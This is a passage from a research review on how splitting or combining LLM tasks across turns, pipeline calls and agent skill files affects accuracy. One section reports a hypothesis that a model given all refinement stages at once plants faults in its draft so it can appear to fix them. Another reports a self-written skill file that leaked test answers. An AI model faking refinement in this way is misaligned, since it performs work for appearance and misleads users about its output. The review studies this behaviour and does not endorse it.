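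Prompts helped much less. Chen and colleagues tried four remedies that need no training, including a standing instruction to wait for all the information before answering, and found marginal gains or even losses. Larger models may follow such an instruction better, but this experiment didn't test any.

### When delivery in pieces does little harm

The results so far suggest that performance drops because requirements are withheld. If so, a user should be able to spread the work itself over several turns with little loss in performance, as long as later messages don't overturn what the model has already done.

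In one experiment, Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate ten-sentence documents from German to English, revealing two more sentences each turn. Neither model lost performance. A new sentence adds to the translation but rarely changes the earlier part.

*From Abstraction to Action* (Lisha and Tsarfaty, 2026) tests Gemma 3 and the newer GPT-5.1 on HEXAGONS, a task in which a model follows written instructions to colour tiles on a board, for instance to draw a blue flower. The models received either the whole procedure at once or one instruction at a time, with the earlier conversation still in view. GPT-5.1, at a low reasoning setting, scored 54.1 with the whole procedure and 52.0 with one instruction at a time. Gemma 3 scored 40.7 and 40.4, respectively.

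| Task and model | What a later message adds | All in one message | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks cut into shards, GPT-4o | A requirement that can change the whole answer | 73.0 | 44.6 |
| Translation, GPT-4o | Two more sentences to translate | 35.9 | 40.9 |
| HEXAGONS, GPT-5.1 | The next drawing instruction | 54.1 | 52.0 |

The scores use different measures, so only the comparisons within a row mean anything. The first row averages GPT-4o's results over the six tasks.

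Splitting a request into two turns can even improve accuracy. In *Cross-lingual Prompting*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 maths problems in ten languages other than English. They sent the entire problem in the first message and asked the model to work out the task in English, then asked it to solve the problem in a second message. When they combined the two requests into one message, accuracy fell by 10.4% on average, probably because the separate turn had made the model write out its understanding before it began to calculate. Both turns were in the same conversation, unlike the separate model calls of a pipeline. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a model that reasons by default may not need the separate turn.

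These results fit the explanation, but they come from different tasks, and no experiment here varied both when the model gets the requirements and whether the steps are sent together. A direct test would compare two versions of the treasurer's task. In one, the first message would give all her requirements, and the five steps would follow one by one. In the other, the five steps would be sent together, but the fact about card payments would be held back.

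The summary task suggests that "withholding requirements" is slightly too narrow. GPT-4.1's score halved on that task, even though each turn brought new documents, much as each turn of the translation task brought new sentences. A summary has to change as documents arrive, while a translation mostly gets longer. Laban and colleagues make a similar distinction and expect performance to suffer most when each new piece of information changes the whole solution.

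Withholding information until later turns also does less harm on some tasks. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions across several turns. Each question required several linked facts, such as who married a man who starred in *Marcus Welby, M.D.* Ten models answered from memory or with a document search. Splitting the questions lowered scores by 17% when the models answered from memory and by 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far.

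One possible reason is that the opening messages are obviously unanswerable. For example, "I'm trying to find out who married someone" doesn't give enough detail to identify anyone. With search, the models asked for clarification in about 41% of their replies. In four of the six tasks in the 2025 experiment, by contrast, models usually attempted an answer from the first turn.

Handa and Azad also show why a CONCAT condition is worth including. Researchers who compared only FULL and SHARDED would attribute the whole of any loss to the conversation, even when rewording caused part of it. Without search, the ten models lost an average of 4.0 points, 2.5 from rewording and 1.5 from delivery over several turns. GPT-5.6 Luna lost more from delivery (5.7 points) than from rewording (2.1). With a simple keyword search, rewording lowered scores by 11.7 points, but delivery over several turns raised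 them by 5.2 because the software searched again after every message.

### Simulated and real users

Laban and colleagues inspected 200 conversations and found that errors in the simulation had put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%. A bigger problem is that the simulated users are unrealistic. They always state the goal first, never change their minds, and have supplied every necessary fact by the end.

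Laban and colleagues argue that real conversations probably go worse, since a real user may never mention the missing fact. But a real user can also correct the model. If the chatbot listed every two-day delay, the treasurer would tell it that those are not discrepancies, whereas the simulated user reveals the next shard without saying what was wrong with the last answer. Corrections like hers might help a model recover, so it isn't clear whether the simulations make the problem look too small or too large.

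The replacement experiments are further from real use. Li and colleagues changed the model's replies but kept the recorded user messages, so a user's "yes" might answer a question that was no longer there. All these simulations also use tasks with fairly definite answers, so the results may not carry over to creative writing.

*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on real patients' questions from 238 conversations with physicians on Reddit. GPT-4o judged the models' answers against the physicians'. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and the other four models declined too. This looks like the same phenomenon, but three of the five models did worse when the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the physicians', and GPT-5's score on the third question dropped to 50.0.

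Munnangi and Savage conclude that patients' follow-up questions are harder. That is plausible, but replacing GPT-5's answers with the physicians' also removed a lot of text, since GPT-5's averaged 386 words and the physicians' 62. Their study has no version in which a patient asks everything in one message, so it can't measure the effect of spreading the questions over several messages. A decline in performance over a real conversation is therefore weak evidence that the model got lost, since the later questions may have been harder regardless of when they were asked.

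## Experiments that split or combine tasks across model calls

Each call in a pipeline starts with a fresh context, unlike a turn in a conversation, so an old draft can do harm only if the software passes it on. But a later call may lack information it needs, such as a fact about the sports hall that an earlier call left out of its output. A pipeline improves results only if making the tasks smaller helps more than losing information between calls hurts.

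### Two early pipelines

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model break a problem into simpler questions and answer them one call at a time. In one example, Amy takes 4 minutes to climb a slide and 1 minute to come down, and the slide closes in 15 minutes. In the first call, the model identifies a simpler question, which is how long one trip takes. In the second, it answers 5 minutes. In the last, it receives the problem with that question and answer, and works out that Amy has time for three trips. Their best-known result was on SCAN, which tests whether a model can turn commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored at least 99% with least-to-most prompting and 16% with chain-of-thought prompting.

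*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) uses a controlling prompt that keeps the whole question and sends pieces of it to separate prompts called handlers, each with its own worked examples. For example, if the task is to join the first letters of the words in a name, one handler splits the name into words and another returns the first letter of a word. Each handler receives only its own sub-question, which is enough for a task like this. With GPT-3, the method outperformed earlier few-shot methods.

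Both methods were tested against other prompts on models that seldom reasoned at length unless prompted to, so their gains are mainly of historical interest. An early sign that splitting a task across calls can lower accuracy came from a 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, cited in *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). They tested one Claude model on four question-answering tasks. The model averaged 86.0% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, 85.6% when it wrote out sub-questions and answered them in a single context, and 81.8% when each sub-question went to a fresh context. Using fresh contexts both increased the number of calls and reduced the information available to each one, so the experiment can't show which change lowered the score.

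### One prompt with the stages, or one call for each

*Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of having a model draft, criticise and refine a summary. The pipeline used a separate call for each stage, while the stepwise prompt asked for all three in one answer. The test used 100 BBC news articles, each paired with a requirement for the summary. GPT-4 judged each summary against one that GPT-4 had written in a single step.

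| GPT-4's summary | Wins | Ties | Losses | Length compared with the one-step summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise prompt, draft | 34 | 40 | 26 | 11% longer |
| Stepwise prompt, refined | 53 | 29 | 18 | 29% longer |
| Pipeline, refined | 77 | 14 | 9 | 54% longer |

The pipeline did best, but its summaries were also the longest, and model judges tend to favour longer text. When two postgraduate students compared the refined summaries for 30 of the articles, they preferred GPT-4's pipeline 14 times and its stepwise prompt 8 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students also preferred the pipeline with GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, so the pipeline probably does produce better summaries, at least with these models.

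Sun and colleagues suggest that a model given all three stages at once may only simulate refinement, planting faults in the draft to correct later. GPT-3.5's refined summaries from the stepwise prompt won only 12 comparisons, the same number as the pipeline's unrefined drafts. GPT-3.5's critiques were far more accurate and complete with the stepwise prompt, as one would expect if it had planted the faults. GPT-4's results fit this explanation less well, because its stepwise drafts beat the one-step summaries more often than they lost, so there is little sign that it planted faults in them.

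The advantage of separate calls also depends heavily on the task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, tested GPT-4o-mini on maths, Python functions (HumanEval), questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) and short stories that had to include the answers to five trivia questions. These are some of the scores:

| Method | MATH | HumanEval | Trivia story | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
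| One call: reason, then answer | 50.1 | 86.2 | 49.6 | 63.2 |
| One call: write a plan, then follow it | 49.4 | 84.5 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| Several calls: write a plan, then carry out its steps | 52.1 | 82.5 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
| Several calls: the same, with independent steps in parallel | 48.0 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 65.2 |

The second and third rows come closest to comparing listing the stages with splitting them into separate calls. Separate calls raised the score by 14 points on the stories and by 3 or less on maths and HotpotQA, but lowered it by 2 on HumanEval. The trivia questions in the stories are unrelated to one another, so a separate call can answer each one without the rest of the story.

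Liu and colleagues report the highest average, 69.4, for the pipeline with parallel steps, compared with 65.7 for a single call that reasons first. But two of the six columns in that average are for stories, one with five trivia questions and one with ten. Over the other four columns, the single call averages 73.2 and the parallel pipeline 72.1. The parallel pipeline used about four times as many tokens as the single-call methods. On the five-question stories, the pipeline in the third row used ten times as many tokens as the single-call method that used the most.

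They therefore built a system that picks a method for each question and switches to another if a check gives the answer a low confidence score. It settled on a single call for about 85% of questions. On HumanEval and HotpotQA, it came close to the best scores with about a quarter of the average token use. In pipeline experiments on MATH with Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, a larger model helped much more with carrying out the steps than with planning them.

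### What a hand-over costs

None of these comparisons separates the effect of splitting a task from the effect of hiding part of it. Bu and colleagues did so by fixing the stages, their prompts and the limit on output, and varying only whether later calls could see the original problem. In their main four-stage pipeline, the first call lists "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". The second writes the expressions to compute, and later calls work out the answer and put it in a fixed format. In the strict version, each call after the first receives only the previous call's output. In the full version, each call also receives the problem. The decomposition tax is the difference:

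tax = accuracy with the problem at every stage − accuracy with only the previous output

The experiments tested 21 open-weight models from nine organisations on 200 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 200 from GSM-Hard, a harder rewrite of GSM8K. The largest tax in the main set of tests was on MATH-500 with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model. The table also includes the three newest models tested.

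| Model | Previous output only | Problem at every stage | Single call | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% | 40.5 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% | 37.0 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% | 22.5 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 10.0 points |

Of the 20 models that ran this pipeline, 17 had a loss clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. The 40.5-point loss was the largest in 118 tests. Across those tests, pipelines whose first call condensed the problem lost 15.2 points on average, while those whose first call restated it lost 3.9.

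The single call still did best in every row. Where it beat the strict pipeline by more than 5 points, giving every stage the problem closed a median of 63% of the gap. The rest of the gap must have another cause, such as an early mistake that later calls don't correct. The full version of the four-stage pipeline beat the single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons. If anything, these comparisons slightly favor the pipeline, because some single-call answers hit the output limit before they finished.

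Adding the problem to every call also makes the prompts longer, and the extra length alone might have helped. To test this, Bu and colleagues ran a placebo on GSM-Hard with three models. They kept the problem's layout and word count but replaced every word, or all but one, with blanks. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did, and it lowered accuracy by 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 points. So the gain on GSM-Hard came from the content of the problem. They ran no placebo on MATH-500, where the largest taxes occurred, though blanks seem unlikely to help there.

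Showing half of the problem's words recovered almost none of the tax, and showing three-quarters recovered 15 to 40%. A maths problem with half its words missing usually can't be solved, so a pipeline that passes on a random excerpt of the problem may do no better than one that passes on nothing.

### Keeping the relationships

Suppose Mary has 13 marbles, three more than twice as many as Tom, and the task is to find how many Tom has. A call that lists only the quantities and the question might pass on 13, 3, 2 and "How many marbles does Tom have?" These numbers are correct, but the list omits how they are related, so it doesn't show whether the next call should calculate (13 − 3) ÷ 2, which gives the right answer of 5, or 13 × 2 + 3, which gives 29.

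Bu and colleagues tested a simple remedy. They told the first call of a three-stage pipeline to pass on "every relationship stated between them" as well as the quantities. They also compared a list with plain prose. For Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the tax in points was:

| What the first call passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

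With the list format, the extra clause lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. Prose may help because it is hard to write a sentence about Tom's marbles without saying how they relate to Mary's. However, the advantage of prose was less consistent, appearing in seven of the nine models on MATH-500 and staying close to zero for most of the models on GSM-Hard.

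The treasurer could lose information in the same way. If her first call turns the receipts into a table of dates, payees and amounts, the table won't show that one transfer to the sports hall covers several receipts. The prompt for the matching call needs to include that fact from her background information, even if the prompt for the first call doesn't.

### Why the repair belongs after the loss

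When only one later call can be shown the original problem, the earliest seems the natural choice, since every call after it depends on its output. To test this, Bu and colleagues built a pipeline in which the first call restates the problem in full and the second condenses it into a list for the third.

On MATH-500, showing the problem to Gemma-3-12B's third call, just after information about the problem had been lost, raised accuracy by 23.5 points. Showing it to every call raised accuracy by 25.0 points. Showing it only to the second call lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. That call already had a full restatement of the problem, and its instructions still told it to condense its input. Showing the problem to the third call worked better than showing it to the second for all seven models tested, on both benchmarks. On MATH-500, showing it only to the second call lowered accuracy for all seven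 models, by 0.5 to 7.0 points.

The third call also does the main solving, so it may benefit most from seeing the problem for that reason, wherever the loss occurs. A second pipeline makes this explanation less likely. It put the condensing call first, so the second call came after the loss, and showing that call the problem helped all seven models on MATH-500. The comparison is imperfect because the second call reads a different kind of input in each pipeline. Bu and colleagues also tried to predict from the wording of the prompts alone which call would do worse without the problem, but their own sealed test refuted the rule. Pipeline builders should therefore measure the effect of restoring the problem at each stage in turn.

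It is uncertain whether the tax would be as large for other models and tasks. The models had between 1 and 24 billion parameters, and a much larger model might write more complete notes for the next call. Both benchmarks are mathematical. On LastLetter, a non-mathematical task, the tax was smaller in all four comparisons, which covered only two models. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 7.5 points on LastLetter with one pipeline and 27.0 on MATH-500. The strict version is also more restrictive than many real pipelines, including least-to-most prompting, which passes on every earlier answer.

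### Fresh calls that keep the problem

*Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (Mitra and Ulukus, 2026) describes a pipeline that avoids most of this loss. Each call to GPT-5-mini starts without the previous conversation but receives the original question and documents, a short summary, and files that earlier calls wrote. For a counting task, one call might list every candidate event in a file, the next might correct the list, and a third might count from the corrected version.

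They compared this with a single run of GPT-5-mini on four benchmarks that use long documents.

| Benchmark | Single run | Chain | Average calls in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 87% | 92% | 1.8 |
| BABILong | 44% | 59% | 2.7 |
| LongBench v2 | 41% | 52% | 2.4 |
| OOLONG-real | 14% | 38% | 3.4 |

The average gain was 13.75 points, at about two and a half times the cost. The gain was smallest on RULER, where many questions only require finding one passage, and largest on OOLONG-real, where the model has to combine many small observations. The treasurer's job is more like OOLONG-real, though her documents are far shorter.

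The single run was allowed less computation, so some of the gain may come from extra work that one long call could also have done. Mitra and Ulukus mention a comparison with equal computation but don't report one. They also warn that if the first call defines an event wrongly, later calls may keep the mistake.

### Several tasks in one prompt

A single call loses nothing between stages, but it can contain too much work. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting 3, 6, 10 or 20 tasks into one prompt. They used only tasks that the model had solved alone in three out of three attempts. The tasks were independent, so a mistake on one couldn't make the next one harder.

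Every model did worse on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 5, at medium reasoning effort, lost about 7 points with ten questions in the prompt. Li and colleagues measured these losses against fresh runs of each question alone, so the drop is not just a result of lucky earlier scores failing to repeat. Nearly all the responses also stayed within the length limit, so the models were not running out of space.

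What shrank was the reasoning for each task. Li and colleagues labelled the tasks so that they could count how many reasoning tokens the open models spent on each. With k tasks in the prompt, the share of its usual reasoning that a task received was roughly:

share = k^m, with a median m of −0.54

The exponent varied widely between models and datasets, from −0.88 to −0.04. At the median, the formula gives:

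| Tasks in the prompt | Reasoning per task | Total reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 times one task |
| 3 | 55% | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 29% | 2.9 times |
| 20 | 20% | 4.0 times |

The models reasoned more when they had more to do, but far less than the added work required. Every task lost about the same proportion of its reasoning, so performance dropped on the tasks that needed long reasoning, which Li and colleagues call fragile. It did not drop on factual questions with one-word answers, which needed little reasoning. When reasoning was cut short from outside, the same pattern of failures appeared, which supports the explanation that shortened reasoning caused them. Li and colleagues don't know why models shorten their reasoning in this way. They could measure the reasoning for each task only in open-weight models, so for Claude Opus 5 the cause is an inference from similar results.

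Accuracy losses differ when the prompt also includes tasks the model doesn't reliably solve. In random groups of six GPQA-Diamond questions, accuracy fell by 0.9 points for Claude Opus 5, 4.0 for Qwen3.8 27B and 25.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A strong model may therefore lose very little accuracy in ordinary use, at least with up to six questions per prompt.

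Grouping tasks can be worthwhile. Li and colleagues put robust tasks into large groups and fragile ones into small groups or on their own. For Claude Opus 5, this cut the number of tokens by 24% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. However, identifying the fragile tasks required repeated tests. When a model instead predicted fragility from the wording, Opus's token use barely fell and its accuracy dropped by 2.0 points. Different models also failed on different tasks, so a grouping that suits one model may not suit another.

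Most of the treasurer's 40 matches are lookups that need little reasoning. Finding which receipts add up to the sports-hall transfer needs much more, so if she moves anything into a separate call, it should be this task.

### One task with a second product

The extra work can also be a second version of the same answer. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of algebra problems, tests whether models can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. The researchers noticed that the models usually worked out an ordinary proof before translating it into Lean. They had mathematicians grade the ordinary proofs that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the 100 hardest problems under four prompts.

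| Prompt | Correct ordinary proofs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary proof only | 43% |
| Ordinary proof, with the Lean statement of the problem shown | 39% |
| Lean proof required | 33% |
| Lean proof required, with the ordinary proof first | 32% |

Asking for Lean as well lowered the score from 43% to 33%, and telling the model to do the mathematics first did not restore it. The requirement itself accounts for 6 of those 10 points, because the prompts that required Lean also showed the problem in Lean. The experiment is suggestive at best, since a 6-point difference could be chance with one attempt at each of 100 problems, and the model, DeepSeek-R1, dates from early 2025.

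Jiang and colleagues propose separate systems for finding a proof and translating it. Passing the proof from one to the other should lose little information, because a complete written proof contains what the translator needs and Lean can check the result. They did not test this pipeline.

### Many instructions for one answer

An answer may also have to satisfy many small requirements at once. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which models write a business report that must include up to 500 specified keywords. The best of the 20 models tested, which came from seven providers, followed only 68% of the instructions when given 500. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models held steady up to a threshold and then declined more sharply.

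The 68% figure is out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeats the test with newer models and finds roughly a tenfold improvement in about a year. Arize is a software vendor, but the direction of the result fits the general progress of models. Keywords are also an easy kind of instruction, because a model can check each one without looking at the others.

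Other instructions are hard to follow even in much smaller numbers, at least for older models. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o always followed a lone instruction to use no commas, but it met a requested sentence count only 73% of the time. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), models followed between 56% and 88% of instructions when given two, and between 39% and 66% when given ten. Adding a second step that revised the answer against the instructions raised these rates by at most 7 percentage points with two instructions and 4 with ten.

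*AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on agent instructions that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Models rarely followed the longest instructions perfectly. The paper recommends splitting tasks with long instructions into sub-tasks with shorter ones, but does not test this. Splitting is risky when a constraint applies to the whole answer. For example, if a report is limited to 500 words, the call that writes the last section can't enforce that limit alone.

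### When combining tasks helped

Son, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Inference*, found that models did better with all the sub-tasks in one prompt than with one sub-task per call, contrary to their expectation. Their benchmark has 5,000 items from 25 tasks, each made up of two or three sub-tasks. Combining the sub-tasks improved GPT-4's performance by up to 12.4% and Llama-2-Chat-70B's by up to 7.3%. Separate calls also took 1.46 times as long on average.

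These are the largest gains, so typical ones were presumably smaller. Still, the result can be reconciled with the losses that Li and colleagues found. The prompts combined only two or three sub-tasks, and the models of early 2024 wrote much less reasoning that a crowded prompt could shorten. Combining related sub-tasks can also help the model with each of them. If a prompt asks for a summary of a complaint and then for a reply to it, the second request shows what the summary should cover. Li and colleagues combined tasks that provided no such help.

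### When splitting should pay

These results can be put into a rough formula. Let s be the chance that a call does its job when it has everything it needs, and h the chance that a hand-over keeps everything the next call needs. A pipeline of three calls then succeeds with probability:

s₁ · h₁ · s₂ · h₂ · s₃

Suppose, as an invented example, that a single call would succeed 60% of the time and each smaller call 95% of the time. The result of splitting the task would then depend heavily on the hand-overs between calls.

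| Pipeline of three calls | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing lost between calls | 86% |
| Each hand-over keeps what is needed 80% of the time | 55% |
| The same, with a check that repairs half of those losses | 69% |

Splitting helps here only if the sub-tasks are easier than the whole task. This is most likely when they are separable, like the trivia questions, or when one of them needs long reasoning that a crowded prompt would cut short. If a single call succeeds 90% of the time, even the pipeline that loses nothing does worse. This is probably why the pipelines gained so little on maths problems that GPT-4o-mini could work through in one answer.

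The easiest way to reduce information loss is to give each call the original request as well as the previous output. This uses more tokens, but GPT-5-mini still improved with chained calls that included the original request, while Gemma-3-12B fell to 15.0% in a strict pipeline that left it out. When the original is too long to repeat, the earlier call should include explicit instructions to keep relationships and conditions as well as facts.

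Checks work best when they don't rely on a model's opinion of its own work, because the model can repeat the mistake the check is meant to catch. Bu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Konstantinou and colleagues in which tests that a model wrote after the code caught 14% of faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently of it. The treasurer can instead use software to confirm that 40 receipts went in and 40 came out, and that a proposed group of receipts adds up to the transfer exactly.

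With only 40 receipts, she should probably start with one complete prompt. A capable model can read all her documents at once, and a pipeline would add hand-overs for little benefit. If the club had 4,000 receipts, she could match the simple ones in batches and send the rest in a separate call. That call would need her full background and the unmatched lines of the statement, because a receipt that looks unpaid in one batch may belong to a transfer in another.

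## Trials of written procedures given to software agents

If the treasurer matches receipts every quarter, she can save the background and steps in a file and give the whole job to an agent. The file can be a skill file or a context file, which agents treat differently.

A skill file covers one class of task. The agent at first sees only the file's name and a short description. If the description seems to fit the job, the agent opens the full instructions, and then any scripts or reference documents stored with them, as Tao, Wu and colleagues explain in *Skill∞* (2026). A context file such as AGENTS.md covers a whole project, and the agent loads all of it at the start of every session, whatever the job. A typical one lists the main folders and may add rules about which parts of the code can use which, according to Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*

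Trials of these files come closest to real multi-step work because the jobs can take a specialist hours and require the agent to read data files, choose tools, run programs and correct its own mistakes. Software then tests the finished product.

### Expert-written skill files on 87 tasks

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SkillsBench*, a benchmark whose latest version has 87 tasks from eight fields. One task is to identify stations at risk of flooding from river data, and another is to make a pivot table in a spreadsheet. They estimate that 81 of the tasks would take a specialist at least an hour. They tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness. Every configuration attempted each task three times with only the task instruction and three times with expert-written skill files also available.

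The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. All 18 configurations improved, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained only 4.1 points while GLM 5.1 gained 25.7. The gains also varied by field:

| Field | Gain in points | Pass rate without files | Pass rate with files | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
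| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Natural science gained three times as much as mathematics. Both started from similar pass rates, so a lack of room to improve can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn less about specialised scientific workflows in training than about mathematics and code. In the flood task, agents without a skill file tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill file gave the US Geological Survey's standard method, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and the function calls to use. With the file, the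 pass rate rose to 68.5%.

A gain in points says little about how much of the remaining work a file took care of, so Li and colleagues also report the normalised gain:

normalised gain = (pass rate with files − pass rate without) / (100% − pass rate without)

With written procedures, Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate in the Claude Code harness rose from 43.0% to 61.2%. That is 18.2 of a possible 57.0 points, or a normalised gain of 31.9%. Normalised gain can rank models differently from points gained. In the OpenHands harness, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained more points than GPT-5.5 (17.2 against 15.8), but GPT-5.5 started from a much higher pass rate and had the larger normalised gain (32.6% against 23.7%).

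Stronger models did not consistently gain less on either measure. The weakest model gained least, perhaps because it couldn't carry out the procedures. Gains also depended on the harness, as Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands. Tao and colleagues ran 83 of the tasks on a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, and found that expert-written files still raised its pass rate from 45.5% to 56.4%.

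### Leaked answers and selected tasks

If a skill file contained the answer to its task, the benchmark would test copying. To prevent this, Li and colleagues required contributors to draw on public files or earlier experience and to write each skill file for a class of problems. An automated check rejected submissions whose files contained task-specific paths, unexplained numbers, expected outputs or commands copied from the reference solution. The task instructions never named the relevant file, so the agent had to find it.

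These controls exclude answers but still allow details about what the tests check. Li and colleagues studied the ten tasks with the largest gains and found files that gave the exact output format or a property of the result that the test checks. A specialist would know many of these details, so including them isn't cheating. But some of the gain came from telling the agent what counts as correct, much as the treasurer does when she defines a discrepancy.

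The selection of tasks is a bigger reason to doubt the average. The organisers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the conditions, and their checklist required a task to be "significantly easier with Skills". Only 87 of 400 submissions passed all the reviews. If, hypothetically, 87 of the rejected tasks had shown no effect, including them would halve the average gain from 16.6 to 8.3 points. The selection makes sense for a benchmark meant to compare how well agents use skill files, but it makes 16.6 points an estimate for tasks where someone already expected a file to help.

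The files were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skill files in general. Li and colleagues did not include a control with irrelevant text of the same length, though such text would be unlikely to teach an agent hydrology.

### Why short files did better

Longer documentation went with smaller gains:

| Length of the skill documentation | Tasks | Gain in points |
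|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 19.0 |
| Standard | 22 | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 38 | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 0.7 |

Similarly, tasks with one to three skill files gained 18 or 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1.

The files lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without the files on some of these tasks, and transcripts of the failed runs suggest why the files hurt performance. In some cases, the file led the agent to use a heavy optimisation procedure when a simple calculation would have passed. In others, a general recipe replaced a better approach that the agent would have chosen by itself, or the file required a framework that the agent couldn't debug. The procedures were usually correct in principle, but they lacked a simpler fallback or any statement of when not to use them.

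A long file has more room for this kind of instruction, and much of its text may be useless. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the text in skill files is not actionable. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang (2026) tested 31 public skill files for web development and found that, within the files that helped, rules about what to avoid helped more than material made up mostly of examples.

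The length results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table, because the same file was never tested at different lengths. Each task had its own files, and tasks that need exhaustive documentation may be harder to help with. The comprehensive group also has only five tasks. The set-up may have put long files at a disadvantage, since the agents dropped the oldest parts of a conversation once it exceeded about 8,000 tokens. An agent that opened a long file early could lose it before finishing the task.

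### Procedures the agents wrote themselves

Having an agent write the procedure could save an expert the effort. Li and colleagues tested this in two sessions. In the first, an agent studied the task and wrote skill files for it, but was told not to solve it. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those files.

| Configuration | No file | Agent's own file | Expert's file |
|---|---|---|---|
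| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Scores fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points when models wrote down their own knowledge. Doing so adds no new facts, so no gain would be expected, but this doesn't explain a drop. Li and colleagues audited a small set of runs that they had chosen for their extreme differences, and found several causes.

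Agents often did not open the instruction files. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent neither listed nor mentioned the files, so they can't have caused those runs to fail or succeed. In Claude Code, the writing and task sessions shared one workspace, and writing the instructions could use up the time for the task. On one job, the agent produced a correct 3D model while preparing its instructions. Because it had been told not to solve the task, it saved the model only in a temporary folder and never delivered it.

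Some files did harm because the agent trusted them. One task asked for the mass of a scanned object. The agent's own file warned, wrongly, that the coordinates were in millimetres, and it included a script that converted them. Both attempts ran the script without question, got every other step right, and submitted a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The expert's file warned against exactly this assumption. (The organisers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too.)

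The best result for a self-written file came from a kind of leak. The file's author had worked inside the graded workspace and listed the faulty components and the elements the test would check. This list gave the fresh agent answers to the test but would be no use for the next job.

Missing runs account for little of the drop, because at most 8 of the 261 were missing for any configuration. The two-session arrangement may account for more. When Tao and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna write its own skill files before starting, its pass rate fell by only 2.6 points. They also tried a method in which an agent runs a draft file, studies the failures, revises it and submits each revision to an independent reviewer:

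| Skill file given to GPT-6 Luna | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written, without test runs | 42.9% |
| Expert-written | 56.4% |
| Agent-written, revised after test runs | 60.7% |

A model can write a good procedure if it sees where its draft fails. Test runs supply information the model lacked at the start, including which of its assumptions were wrong. The runs take a lot of compute, averaging 8.7 million input tokens per file, and they require a task that software can score. The treasurer could do a smaller version by having the agent draft a procedure and test it on last quarter's receipts, for which she already has the right answers.

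### Trials of context files

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found much less benefit from context files. They collected 138 bug fixes and feature requests from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted every task once with no context file, once with a file that a model had written, and once with the developers' own file. The results were:

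| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
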